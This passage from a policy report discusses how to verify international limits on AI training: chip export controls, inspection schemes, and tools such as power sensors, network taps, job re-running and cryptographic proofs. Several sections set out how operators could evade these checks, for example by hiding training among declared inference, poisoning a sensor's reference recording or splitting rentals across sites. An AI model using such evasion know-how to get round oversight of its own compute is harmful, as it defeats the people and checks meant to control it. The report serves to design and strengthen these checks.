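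CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* warns that customers' governments might forbid them to share monitoring data with the United States. Most people CSIS interviewed wanted the chip manufacturer to receive the data and report only anomalies. That might reassure Malaysia, but China would hardly let an American chip company decide what counts as an anomaly. In a treaty between rivals, a neutral inspectorate would have to make that decision.

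Suppose the French developer secretly lets a Chinese company's subsidiary use half the chips for a forbidden training run. Malaysia can cut the power the same day if its law prohibits the run. Singapore can press the owner to end the lease, France can prosecute the developer, and the United States can refuse to supply more chips. Only Malaysia can stop the run directly, and it may have the least interest in doing so, because the cluster brings in money and the model belongs to foreigners. The agreement should therefore require the host state to stop the chips within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, and leave most of the punishment to the states where the companies are based.

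### How American officials check chips abroad

The United States already checks exported goods in other countries through BIS, its export control agency. BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, visit the buyer, or approve a data centre operator in advance.

Licence conditions can cover remote users as well as the buyer. Under the January 2026 rule for selling H200-class chips to China, the recipient must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before export (Federal Register, 2026). Tang and Tran think such conditions will be very hard to verify inside China, where chips can change hands after import and shell companies can hide the real user.

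Their working group thought it would be "quite doable" to set similar conditions for data centres elsewhere, since the conditions can be part of the export licence. When a foreigner rents chips in Virginia, no chips are exported, so the legal position is less clear. American officials may therefore have firmer authority over the Johor cluster than over foreigners' use of a cluster in the United States. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act to address this. A second bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

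The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out end-use checks to see whether buyers keep to the conditions. Officers visit a buyer before shipment to confirm that it is genuine, or afterwards to see where the goods went. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Export control officers based at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks.

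Sources differ on how many officers there are. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) put the number at 11 in 2025, with dozens of countries not assigned to any officer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). BIS may have hired more officers, or the higher figure may include other staff. If 11 officers did the 1,620 checks, each averaged about 147 a year, or nearly three a week.

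Those checks cover every kind of controlled export, including firearms and aircraft parts. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald's summary of an IAPS working paper, says that BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips and that one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer would be responsible for the Johor cluster and every other controlled American export to the region.

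The checks are also less reliable than one would expect from their number. In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* found that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) reports that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported there each year, and that managers did not always make sure that officers carried out the checks or that supervisors reviewed them on time. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations.

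A foreign government can also delay a visit. In 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List because nobody had scheduled checks on them in time (Kurland 2024). Being listed makes it harder for them to buy American goods. Under the policy behind those listings, BIS waits 60 days before it starts the process of listing a party. That delay may be acceptable for a machine tool, but the Johor cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days.

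### What more money would buy

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, a 91.5% increase, along with 1,077 positions. Congress had not enacted the request when Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) described it in June. Kessler's testimony explains how the enforcement unit would grow.

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
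|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Another IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), likewise finds that $450 million would not fully close the gap, and points to outdated technology as well as the small budget. The $450 million request is about 1.5% of the $30 billion that Epoch AI gives as the typical cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

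Larger fines could make each check more effective. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the head of BIS enforcement, gives the maximum fine as about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, the maximum would be $1.6 billion. A fine of that size would deter a large company, but not a shell company that has already moved its money.

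BIS could make fewer visits by approving trustworthy operators in advance. The United States opened its validated end-user programme to data centres in 2024. An approved operator can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and in return may have to improve security, bar certain people and accept inspections by American officials (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The two governments may also exchange assurances about the site, so the host state can agree, before the chips arrive, to let inspectors in.

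Approval is useful only if officials are willing to withdraw it. In September 2025, for example, BIS revoked approvals that had let foreign-owned chip factories in China receive equipment without individual licences. But withdrawing a data centre's approval stops only future shipments and leaves the chips already there in place.

### Paying private auditors to visit

IAPS proposes that private companies do many of the visits. Under a scheme Grunewald describes, importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, although no such accreditation exists yet. Accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS and TÜV could apply for it. The auditor would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the records and open a few servers to inspect them. BIS would approve each audit plan and could punish an auditor that failed to follow it.

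The paper estimates that if auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 840 visits a year, nearly half as many as BIS made for all goods in 2025. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 a visit. Even at $25,000 a visit, the figure assumed earlier when comparing inspections with pings, the total would be $21 million a year, or $21 per chip.

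Cost is therefore not a serious objection, but the 95% figure needs careful interpretation. A randomly chosen chip is likely to be in a large data centre, which auditors would visit often. Smugglers would probably prefer small sites and new companies, where detection would be less likely. BIS could correct for this by requiring extra visits to customers with short histories or unclear owners.

The payment arrangement is also a weakness, because an importer would prefer an auditor that finds nothing. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by collecting a fee from importers and assigning the auditors itself. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. Assigning auditors would add work, but probably not much.

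Private auditors would have an advantage in Johor because they could enter under a contract with the operator rather than as agents of a foreign government. Malaysia could still forbid the visits or restrict what the auditors sent abroad.

### The 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS later warned in a policy statement that supplying chips for AI training could require a licence, but only if the supplier knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

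A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows the site will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees.

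"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 with either 16-bit numbers (990 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,980 × 8), so this unit avoids the argument over number formats described earlier.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

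This threshold is low for frontier AI, since a cluster of that size would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. In the example, the Chinese subsidiary using 10,000 chips in Johor would be at about 13 times the threshold.

The rule also applies when a cluster's use changes after export. The owner, the operator or "other party making the transfer" must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In Johor, that party could be the Singaporean owner, the Malaysian operator or the French tenant. Each might expect another to apply, so their contract should name the one responsible.

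Malaysia is also one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to which shipments of advanced chips now need a licence regardless of who the tenant is. American companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud firm would therefore need a licence for its next shipment, while an American competitor in Malaysia might only need the exporter to file a report.

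The rule is less effective against a company that rents from many places. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which are networked to share work as one system. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators would have 14,000, while every operator stayed below the threshold. Tang and Tran point out that catching this would require comparing identities, payments and patterns of use across accounts, most of which belong to lawful customers. Operators in different countries may be barred from exchanging such data.

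It is too early to judge how well the rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. The rule provides no new inspectors, so BIS will depend heavily on operators to investigate their own customers. But it gives host governments a reason to help, because BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

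### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres with American chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a CSET brief, compares four projects using public information up to October 2025. G42 is an AI company aligned with the Emirati government, and HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Project | Who controls the building | Who runs the computing | Oversight made public by October 2025 |
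|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | American export licence and an agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms, as planned | A partnership between the two governments, with details unsettled |
| Amazon–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon | Ordinary export controls and company compliance |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Ordinary export controls and company compliance |

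The Microsoft–G42 agreement has the most developed terms. G42 must identify its customers and exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the Emirati courts. The agreement is useful to Microsoft, but its text is secret and it gives outside inspectors no right to enter. It seems to cover only the computing that Microsoft runs, so G42 could have other clusters in the same country under different rules.

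For the later projects, Chavez expected American licences to require activity logs, audits and a right of inspection, and to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel. The BIS annual report says the agreements with both countries contain "strong security conditions", but describes them only in general terms. A right of inspection would let inspectors enter, but its value would depend on how much notice they must give and whether they may open servers or only tour the halls.

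A government's access to information about a cluster depends partly on who runs it. Under a preliminary deal, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to American companies operating there and 100,000 to G42. American courts can compel the American companies to produce records about their chips, but for G42's, officials would depend on licence conditions and Emirati cooperation. Although G42's share is smaller, each year's supply would equal five Johor clusters, and it deserves most of the inspectors' time.

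### Who should inspect

Under all these American arrangements, BIS can ask to see chips in Malaysia or the UAE, but neither country gains a right to see chips in Texas. Avellar suggests that methods tested in export control could later support international AI agreements. This is true of practical methods, such as counting servers and checking customers, but less true of the institutions, since China would not accept a finding just because BIS or a BIS-accredited auditor had made it.

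Bilateral checks are the quickest to arrange. The United States already has export enforcement agreements with the European Union, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. Recent trade deals also require several partners to align with American controls. Two governments can also tailor access to a particular site. But the Johor cluster alone involves four countries. An agreement between Washington and Kuala Lumpur would not oblige the French developer to explain its code, and would give Beijing no evidence.

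Under mutual recognition, each state would audit the clusters on its own soil to a common standard, and the others would accept the results. Malaysian auditors could enter the Johor site without diplomatic arrangements and keep most of the records in the country. This would suit ordinary commercial sites, especially if a low threshold meant auditing more than a thousand of them. But a state that wanted to cheat would be auditing its own clusters.

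Inspectors may not be impartial even when nobody intends to cheat. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that American trade staff carried out some end-use checks on firearms, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had too little guidance to be sure those staff were qualified and impartial. A ministry that had spent years attracting data centres might likewise find it awkward to fail one in an inspection.

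Foreign inspectors could repeat a random sample of the audits. If they repeated 10%, a state that falsified the audit of one site would have a 10% chance of being caught. If it falsified five, the chance would be about 41%. Those odds are a reasonable deterrent for small sites, but too weak for a cluster that could break the main limit by itself.

The best argument for an international inspectorate is that it could combine evidence that no single government holds. It could match American sales records, the Singaporean lease, Malaysian power data and the French declaration without revealing each government's secrets to the others. Its staff could also inspect American and Chinese sites under the same rules. But it would take years to build, its members might block unwelcome findings, and one leak could expose companies in dozens of countries. It would also need staff and money on a scale that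 BIS has not managed to obtain for a single country's exports.

These options can work together. An international team should visit the largest clusters, or American and Chinese inspectors should do so jointly if only those two states sign. National auditors could cover the rest, with foreign inspectors repeating their checks. Malaysia should consent to inspections of a site like Johor when the chips arrive, so that inspectors don't have to negotiate entry after something has gone wrong.

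### Military and classified sites

Armed forces want the same chips as commercial developers. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a New York Times report that China's military tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips before and after the United States imposed export controls. The planned uses reportedly included work by units that develop nuclear weapons and conduct cyberattacks. A treaty that exempted military sites would leave out some of the users its members worried about most.

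Even a small exemption would matter. If China could keep 5% of its end-2025 stock of AI chips in closed military sites, it would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents there, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. The same percentage of the larger American stock would allow more.

States could instead agree on a fixed number of chips for closed sites. Inspectors would count the chips going in and coming out, and check that the power supply was no larger than those chips needed, but they would not see the work inside. This would limit the size of a secret training run without preventing one, so the number would have to be low enough for the other side to tolerate the worst use of those chips.

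Foreign bases and shared data centres are harder to verify. If the American military ran a cluster on a base in the Gulf, the host state might have no right to enter and could not honestly vouch for what was there. In that case, the state that controls the base should declare the chips. If an intelligence agency rented part of a commercial data centre, the operator could put the agency's chips in a separate room with its own power meter and network connection. Inspectors could then check the rest of the building normally, and the chips in the closed room would count towards the national allowance of the agency's country.

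### States outside the agreement

A developer facing strict limits could move its training to a country that had not signed the agreement. Inspectors would have no right to enter, but members would still have some control over the supply of chips. They could refuse to sell chips to any buyer that did not accept inspections, whether or not its government had joined. The main nuclear exporting states have had a similar policy since 1992, generally refusing to sell reactors and nuclear fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states that do not accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

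Conditions on chip sales would work best if the United States and China both imposed them. A buyer that rejected American conditions today might turn to Huawei, but it would have few alternatives if China required the same conditions. An agreement between the two countries could then cover the Johor cluster through the terms of sale, even if Malaysia never signed it.

Conditions on new sales would not apply to chips a non-member already had. Members could forbid their own companies to rent those chips, much as the American rule now restricts renting to Chinese companies, and could refuse to supply spare parts and software updates. But the chips would still work for years. Members should therefore register exports and secure inspection rights before a country has enough chips to do without new purchases.

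## Checking what a counted cluster is used for

An inspectorate can know where every chip is and still not know whether an operator has broken a limit on training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has the same chips in the same racks whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 10^15 operations a second for each chip, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. If it then went back to serving customers, the next count would still match the register.

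A correct count puts an upper limit on how much work the cluster could have done. In compute accounting, the inspectorate calculates that limit and checks that the cluster's declared uses add up to it.

### Adding up the chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster submits this account covering 90 days.

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
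| Available (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 216 million |
| Serving customers | 120 million |
| Permitted training | 35 million |
| Research experiments | 30 million |
| Idle or under repair | 15 million |
| Remainder | 16 million |

To see whether the remainder matters, the inspectorate converts it into operations:

- One chip-hour: 10^15 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^18 operations.
- A run of 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours.
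- The remainder: 16 million × 3.6 × 10^18 ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 operations.

The remainder is too small for a run of 10^26. But the idle time is only the operator's claim, and the remainder and idle time together come to 31 million chip-hours, which would be enough. The inspectorate therefore has to confirm that the chips reported as idle were idle. The 7% in this example is a plausible share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has the same figure in its sample compute allocation disclosure.

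How precisely an operator must account for its chips' time depends on the rule. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.13% of this cluster's available time. Few operators could account for their chips' time that precisely, so this method alone would be a poor way to enforce the MIRI draft's ban.

An account can also add up and still be false, because the operator wrote every entry. If 28 million of the 120 million chip-hours recorded as customer work went into a forbidden run, the total would be the same. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a technical design, argues that checking totals is not enough. That is right for a rule that operators may run only approved models, which requires evidence about individual jobs. For a cap of 10^26 operations, totals are still useful because inspectors can use them to see how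 much work they have to find evidence for.

### Six ways to test the entries

Evidence about individual jobs is sensitive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes the sceptics' view that countries would refuse any measure that might leak trade secrets. Most of the tools below are therefore designed to answer the inspectorate's questions without giving it the underlying data.

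| Tool | What someone must install | Who must trust it | Can existing sites use it? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator logs | Software that records each job and fingerprints the record | The inspectorate must trust the entries unless other evidence confirms them | Yes | Ready |
| Network taps | Devices on data cables | Each side trusts its own devices, and both inspect the wiring | Yes, in principle | Prototype |
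| Power and current sensors | Meters or coils on power cables | The inspectorate must trust the installation and the reference recording | Yes | Experiment |
| Re-running a sample | A separate, secure cluster and stored inputs and outputs | The operator must trust it to keep secrets, and the inspectorate to report honestly | Yes | Prototype |
| Chip security features | Software, keys and protection against physical attack | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Only if the chips have them | On sale, with serious limits |
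| Cryptographic proofs | Proving software and some spare chips | Both sides must trust the mathematics and the programs | Yes | Prototype, for inference only |

### Logs and network taps

Logs are the easiest place to start, since cloud companies already meter their customers' use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists hard-to-falsify audit trails as one of four ways to check developers. A cryptographic fingerprint taken when the operator writes an entry prevents undetected changes later, but the entry may have been false from the start. Invoices and tenants' own records can expose some false entries, unless the tenant is colluding with the operator.

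Network taps collect evidence that does not depend on the operator's own records. Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting system, described earlier, covers cables at the edge of a data centre. The working draft uses the same method but puts the taps inside the data centre, next to the chips. When the inspectorate picks fingerprints to check, isolated computers at the site examine the matching data and release only an agreed result, such as whether an approved model did the work.

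The taps can't run new software, which leaves little for a hacker to attack. Several devices from different supply chains can fingerprint the same traffic and compare results, so neither side has to rely on the other's chips. Inspectors still need to watch the cabling and the people who handle it. The draft also calls for sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals, because these could carry data out of a server without passing through a tap.

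Storing the traffic is a large practical problem. If each of 100,000 chips has a 400-gigabit connection and uses 10% of it on average, the cluster produces about 43 exabytes (43 million terabytes) of internal traffic a day. No operator could keep that for long. The draft proposes instead that the operator reproduce the traffic when challenged. The operator would then store only what went into each job, but would have to repeat the job exactly, which is difficult on AI chips.

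The draft's targets are to install the equipment within weeks or months and to keep its cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. At $40,000 a chip, 1% is $400 per chip, or $40 million for this cluster. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet that target.

### Kimpson's current sensor

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a chip's pattern of electricity use could reveal forbidden training. The experiment used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and senses the current without touching the wire.

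Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current while a GPU was idle, training or running inference. A statistical model learned only from the recordings of permitted activity, idling and inference, and flagged anything that looked different. Inspectors using this approach would not need examples of forbidden training, which an operator would be unlikely to supply.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, the model caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

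One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip. A naive extrapolation to 100,000 chips looks much worse:

- False alarms per hour: 100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400.
- False alarms per day: about 273,000.

The calculation assumes that every chip has its own sensor and produces false alarms at the rate Kimpson measured. That rate rests on a single alarm, which is very weak evidence. The true rate could easily be anywhere from one alarm every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours, so the cluster would produce between about 7,000 and 1.5 million a day.

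Instead of investigating each alarm separately, inspectors could look for large groups of chips that stay in alarm together. If a false alarm lasts a minute, about 190 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, whereas a forbidden run on 13,000 chips would set off thousands of alarms for weeks. A run on 130 chips would be harder to pick out, and a software update could change the current on every chip at once, so someone would have to test this method on a real cluster.

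The reference recording is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake would be obvious. But if an operator trains a model while the inspectorate is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and check independently what the chips are running at the time. They would probably have to repeat the recording when the operator introduces a new model or type of chip. The experiment also can't show how well the sensor would work against a government with years to study it.

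Sensors have an advantage over reports from the chips themselves when a hostile state controls the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says outside measurements are likely to withstand some kinds of manipulation better. It adds that their lack of detail may be a benefit, because rough measurements reveal fewer commercial secrets.

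### Re-running a sample of the work

A sensor can suggest that a chip was doing inference, but not that it was running the declared model. To check the model, the inspectorate can rerun a job on a trusted cluster using its recorded input and compare the output with the original.

Re-running declared jobs makes false records hard to invent. An operator that claims a model produced a certain answer needs the answer that model would give, and the surest way to get it is to run the model. If the operator had diverted 28 million of its 120 million inference chip-hours, 23% of the declared work would never have happened. Twelve random checks, weighted by chip-hours, would have a 96% chance of including some of that missing work. If the diverted chip-hours were only enough for a run of 10^24 operations, the same chance of detection would take about 1,300 checks. The inspectorate should also time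 the jobs it re-runs, because an operator could do all the declared work but exaggerate how long it took.

AI chips don't always give exactly the same result twice. They round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and that change can occasionally lead a model to produce a different word. An ordinary fingerprint of the calculation would then not match, even though nobody cheated.

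*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by fingerprinting the model's intermediate results. The fingerprints tolerate small numerical differences but can reveal unauthorised changes to the model. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a working prototype that re-runs jobs and also overcomes this problem.

Re-running training takes much more computation than re-running inference. The 35 million chip-hours of permitted training in the example equal about 16,000 chips working for the full 90 days. A trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would need 160 hours, almost a week, to repeat one hour of that run. It would also need the model's complete state at the start of that hour, which the operator would have to save.

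The trusted cluster handles real data and model weights, so it must satisfy two parties with opposite fears. The working draft proposes keeping it at the operator's site with no outside connection, having separate computers check each result, and wiping those computers' memory afterwards. These precautions seem sensible, but both sides would have to build and guard another secure facility.

A mismatch still doesn't show its cause, which could be cheating, faulty software or a stray error in memory. According to the draft, a state could dismiss every discovery as a malfunction, while treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Both sides would have to test the system for ordinary errors first and agree on how each investigation will proceed.

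### Security features in the chip

The confidential computing feature built into the newest AI chips can also produce a signed statement that a chip is running specific code with a specific model loaded, and that nobody has tampered with either. Some existing data centres could therefore use this feature without replacing hardware.

An inspectorate that accepts the signature has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages the keys. China is unlikely to trust Nvidia in this way, or the United States to trust Huawei. The AViD summary adds that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are usually unsuitable for large-scale training, or for the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

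Another obstacle is the lack of common standards. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of IAPS argues that much of the technology exists, but that governments can't require it or make agreements about it until a precise standard defines it. Writing one would be useful even for domestic audits, where everyone may already trust the chip designer.

At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined an approach that could avoid refitting data centres, in which the inspectorate would test what is in a chip's memory. For instance, it could fill an idle chip's memory with random data and ask for parts of it back at unpredictable times. A chip that had made room for a training job would have lost some of the data and could not answer quickly. The idea is at an early stage, but it could be one way to check the 15 million idle chip-hours in the example.

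### FlashProve and the cost of a proof

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or requiring anyone to re-run it. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered them infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

In November, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that is much faster. The operator first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to a set of model weights. It can then attach a proof to any answer, which anyone can use to check that the answer came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists several possible uses, including checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

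The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measurements:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens (word fragments) a second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |
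| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Preparation | 39 minutes for each model, enough for about 16 million requests |

At that speed, a proof for 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

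Proving every answer would still be impractical. A proof takes 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so proving 120 million chip-hours of inference would take 8.6 billion chip-hours, 40 times the capacity of the whole cluster. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take 4% of its capacity, and one in 10,000 would take 0.4%. The inspectorate can sample far fewer answers than that. The 10^24 example required 1,300 checks, and one H100 could produce that many proofs in under three and a half hours, though larger models would take longer. The operator must also record its answers before it learns which ones the inspectorate will pick.

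FlashProve needs no special chip, so it can run in existing data centres, and neither side has to trust the other's hardware. But a mistake in the checking program might let a false proof through, and one in the proving program might leak secrets. The team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that there is no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The proving program has had no such formal check. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

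A valid proof also doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. An operator could prove every sampled answer and still train a forbidden model during hours it had declared idle. The inspectorate would still need compute accounting, along with sensors or taps to look for undeclared work. Proofs for training are further off, although the AViD summary mentions two research groups studying how to prove how much computation a training run used.

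### What engineers have built so far

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, profiles a small group of engineers working on equipment of this kind. One of the companies involved is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s with a method for re-running inference despite small numerical differences. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a chip's memory is empty.

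The start-up Lucid Computing is fitting verification devices to racks of H100 servers so that others can attack the devices. A government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than letting a company test its own product, and successful attacks would be more informative than another demonstration under favorable conditions.

More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop in May. They discussed Rinberg's prototype, as well as early work on power signatures and on securely logging models' inputs and outputs so that the computation can be re-run later. The organisers concluded that many of the approaches were not ready to deploy at scale.

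A rack of 72 chips is less than a thousandth of the cluster in the example, so these pilots can't yet show how often a large system would raise false alarms or how much it would cost. David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that if states banned training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools were ready.

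### Should states permit only inference at first?

The tools for verifying inference are further along than those for verifying training, so states could begin by banning all training and allowing data centres to run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a cap on operations. Training verification would let some training continue, but Lui considers it arguably more demanding. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes verifying inference first and training later.

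There is a good technical case for that order. If all training is forbidden, inspectors only have to detect it, whereas under a cap they also have to measure it. Inspectors can re-run an answer in seconds, but re-running an hour of a large training run could occupy a small trusted cluster for a week. FlashProve already works for inference on a large model. Companies also have a reason to want such checks, which could show that no employee or hacker had tampered with a model. Meanwhile, data centres could keep earning money from customers.

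Lui's post warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into verifying inference alone, though it does not dismiss inference-only verification as useless or argue for going straight to training verification. There are practical reasons to take the warning seriously. In the example, an inference-only rule would stop 65 million chip-hours of training and experiments, or 30% of the cluster's capacity. Some of that work might correct dangerous faults in models already in use. A government that thought the ban stopped too much useful work might refuse to sign the agreement, or leave it later.

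Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so inspectors could also correctly confirm that an approved model was generating answers and still not know that the operator planned to train another model on them.

Ending a ban would also be difficult. If engineers had neglected training verification during the ban, states would have to either extend it or allow training that nobody could check.

Inference-only rules still look like the better start for most clusters, because states could implement them sooner. A few sites with resident inspectors could be allowed limited training, so that engineers could develop the harder checks there. If a site trained a model on 16,000 chips for 90 days, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could re-run 135 of the 2,160 hours in the same time. If the operator had falsified 1% of the hours, a random sample of that size would have about a 75% chance of including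 at least one of them. The trusted cluster would add about 6% to the site's chip count.

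## Reporting duties and the cost to operators

Most of the checks described so far start from a company's own reports, such as a list of chips, a log of jobs or a notice of a planned training run. Writing these reports takes staff time, and confirming them takes equipment and chips and sometimes interrupts paying work. Few governments require such reports yet. The frontier AI laws in force in December 2026 require developers to report information about their models but almost nothing about clusters.

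### The American proposal of 2024

In September 2024 BIS, the American export control agency, proposed the reporting rule mentioned earlier, with its threshold of 10^20 operations a second. A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months, according to the text in the Federal Register (2024):

- train a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, build or come to possess a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines.

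The text ruled out data-sheet speeds that depend on skipping zeros but did not name a number format, so the cluster threshold could still have meant either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s.

The reporting itself would have worked like this:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company emails BIS a notice of what it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
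3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it.
4. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
5. A company with nothing new to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row and can then stop.

The draft rule required BIS to ask about four topics: training plans and their security, who holds the model weights and how they protect them, the results of safety tests, and anything else about safety or national security. All four mainly concern models. The executive order behind the rule had also called for reports of the location and total computing power of every large cluster, the two facts an inspectorate would want first. The draft allowed BIS to ask about these but did not require it to.

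The Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on, also lets the government inspect companies' records and premises. The proposal did not use that power, so nobody would have checked the companies' declarations.

BIS estimated that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, which would cost about $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That figure is probably too low for a company with several large clusters. Many more sites would also exceed the cluster threshold today.

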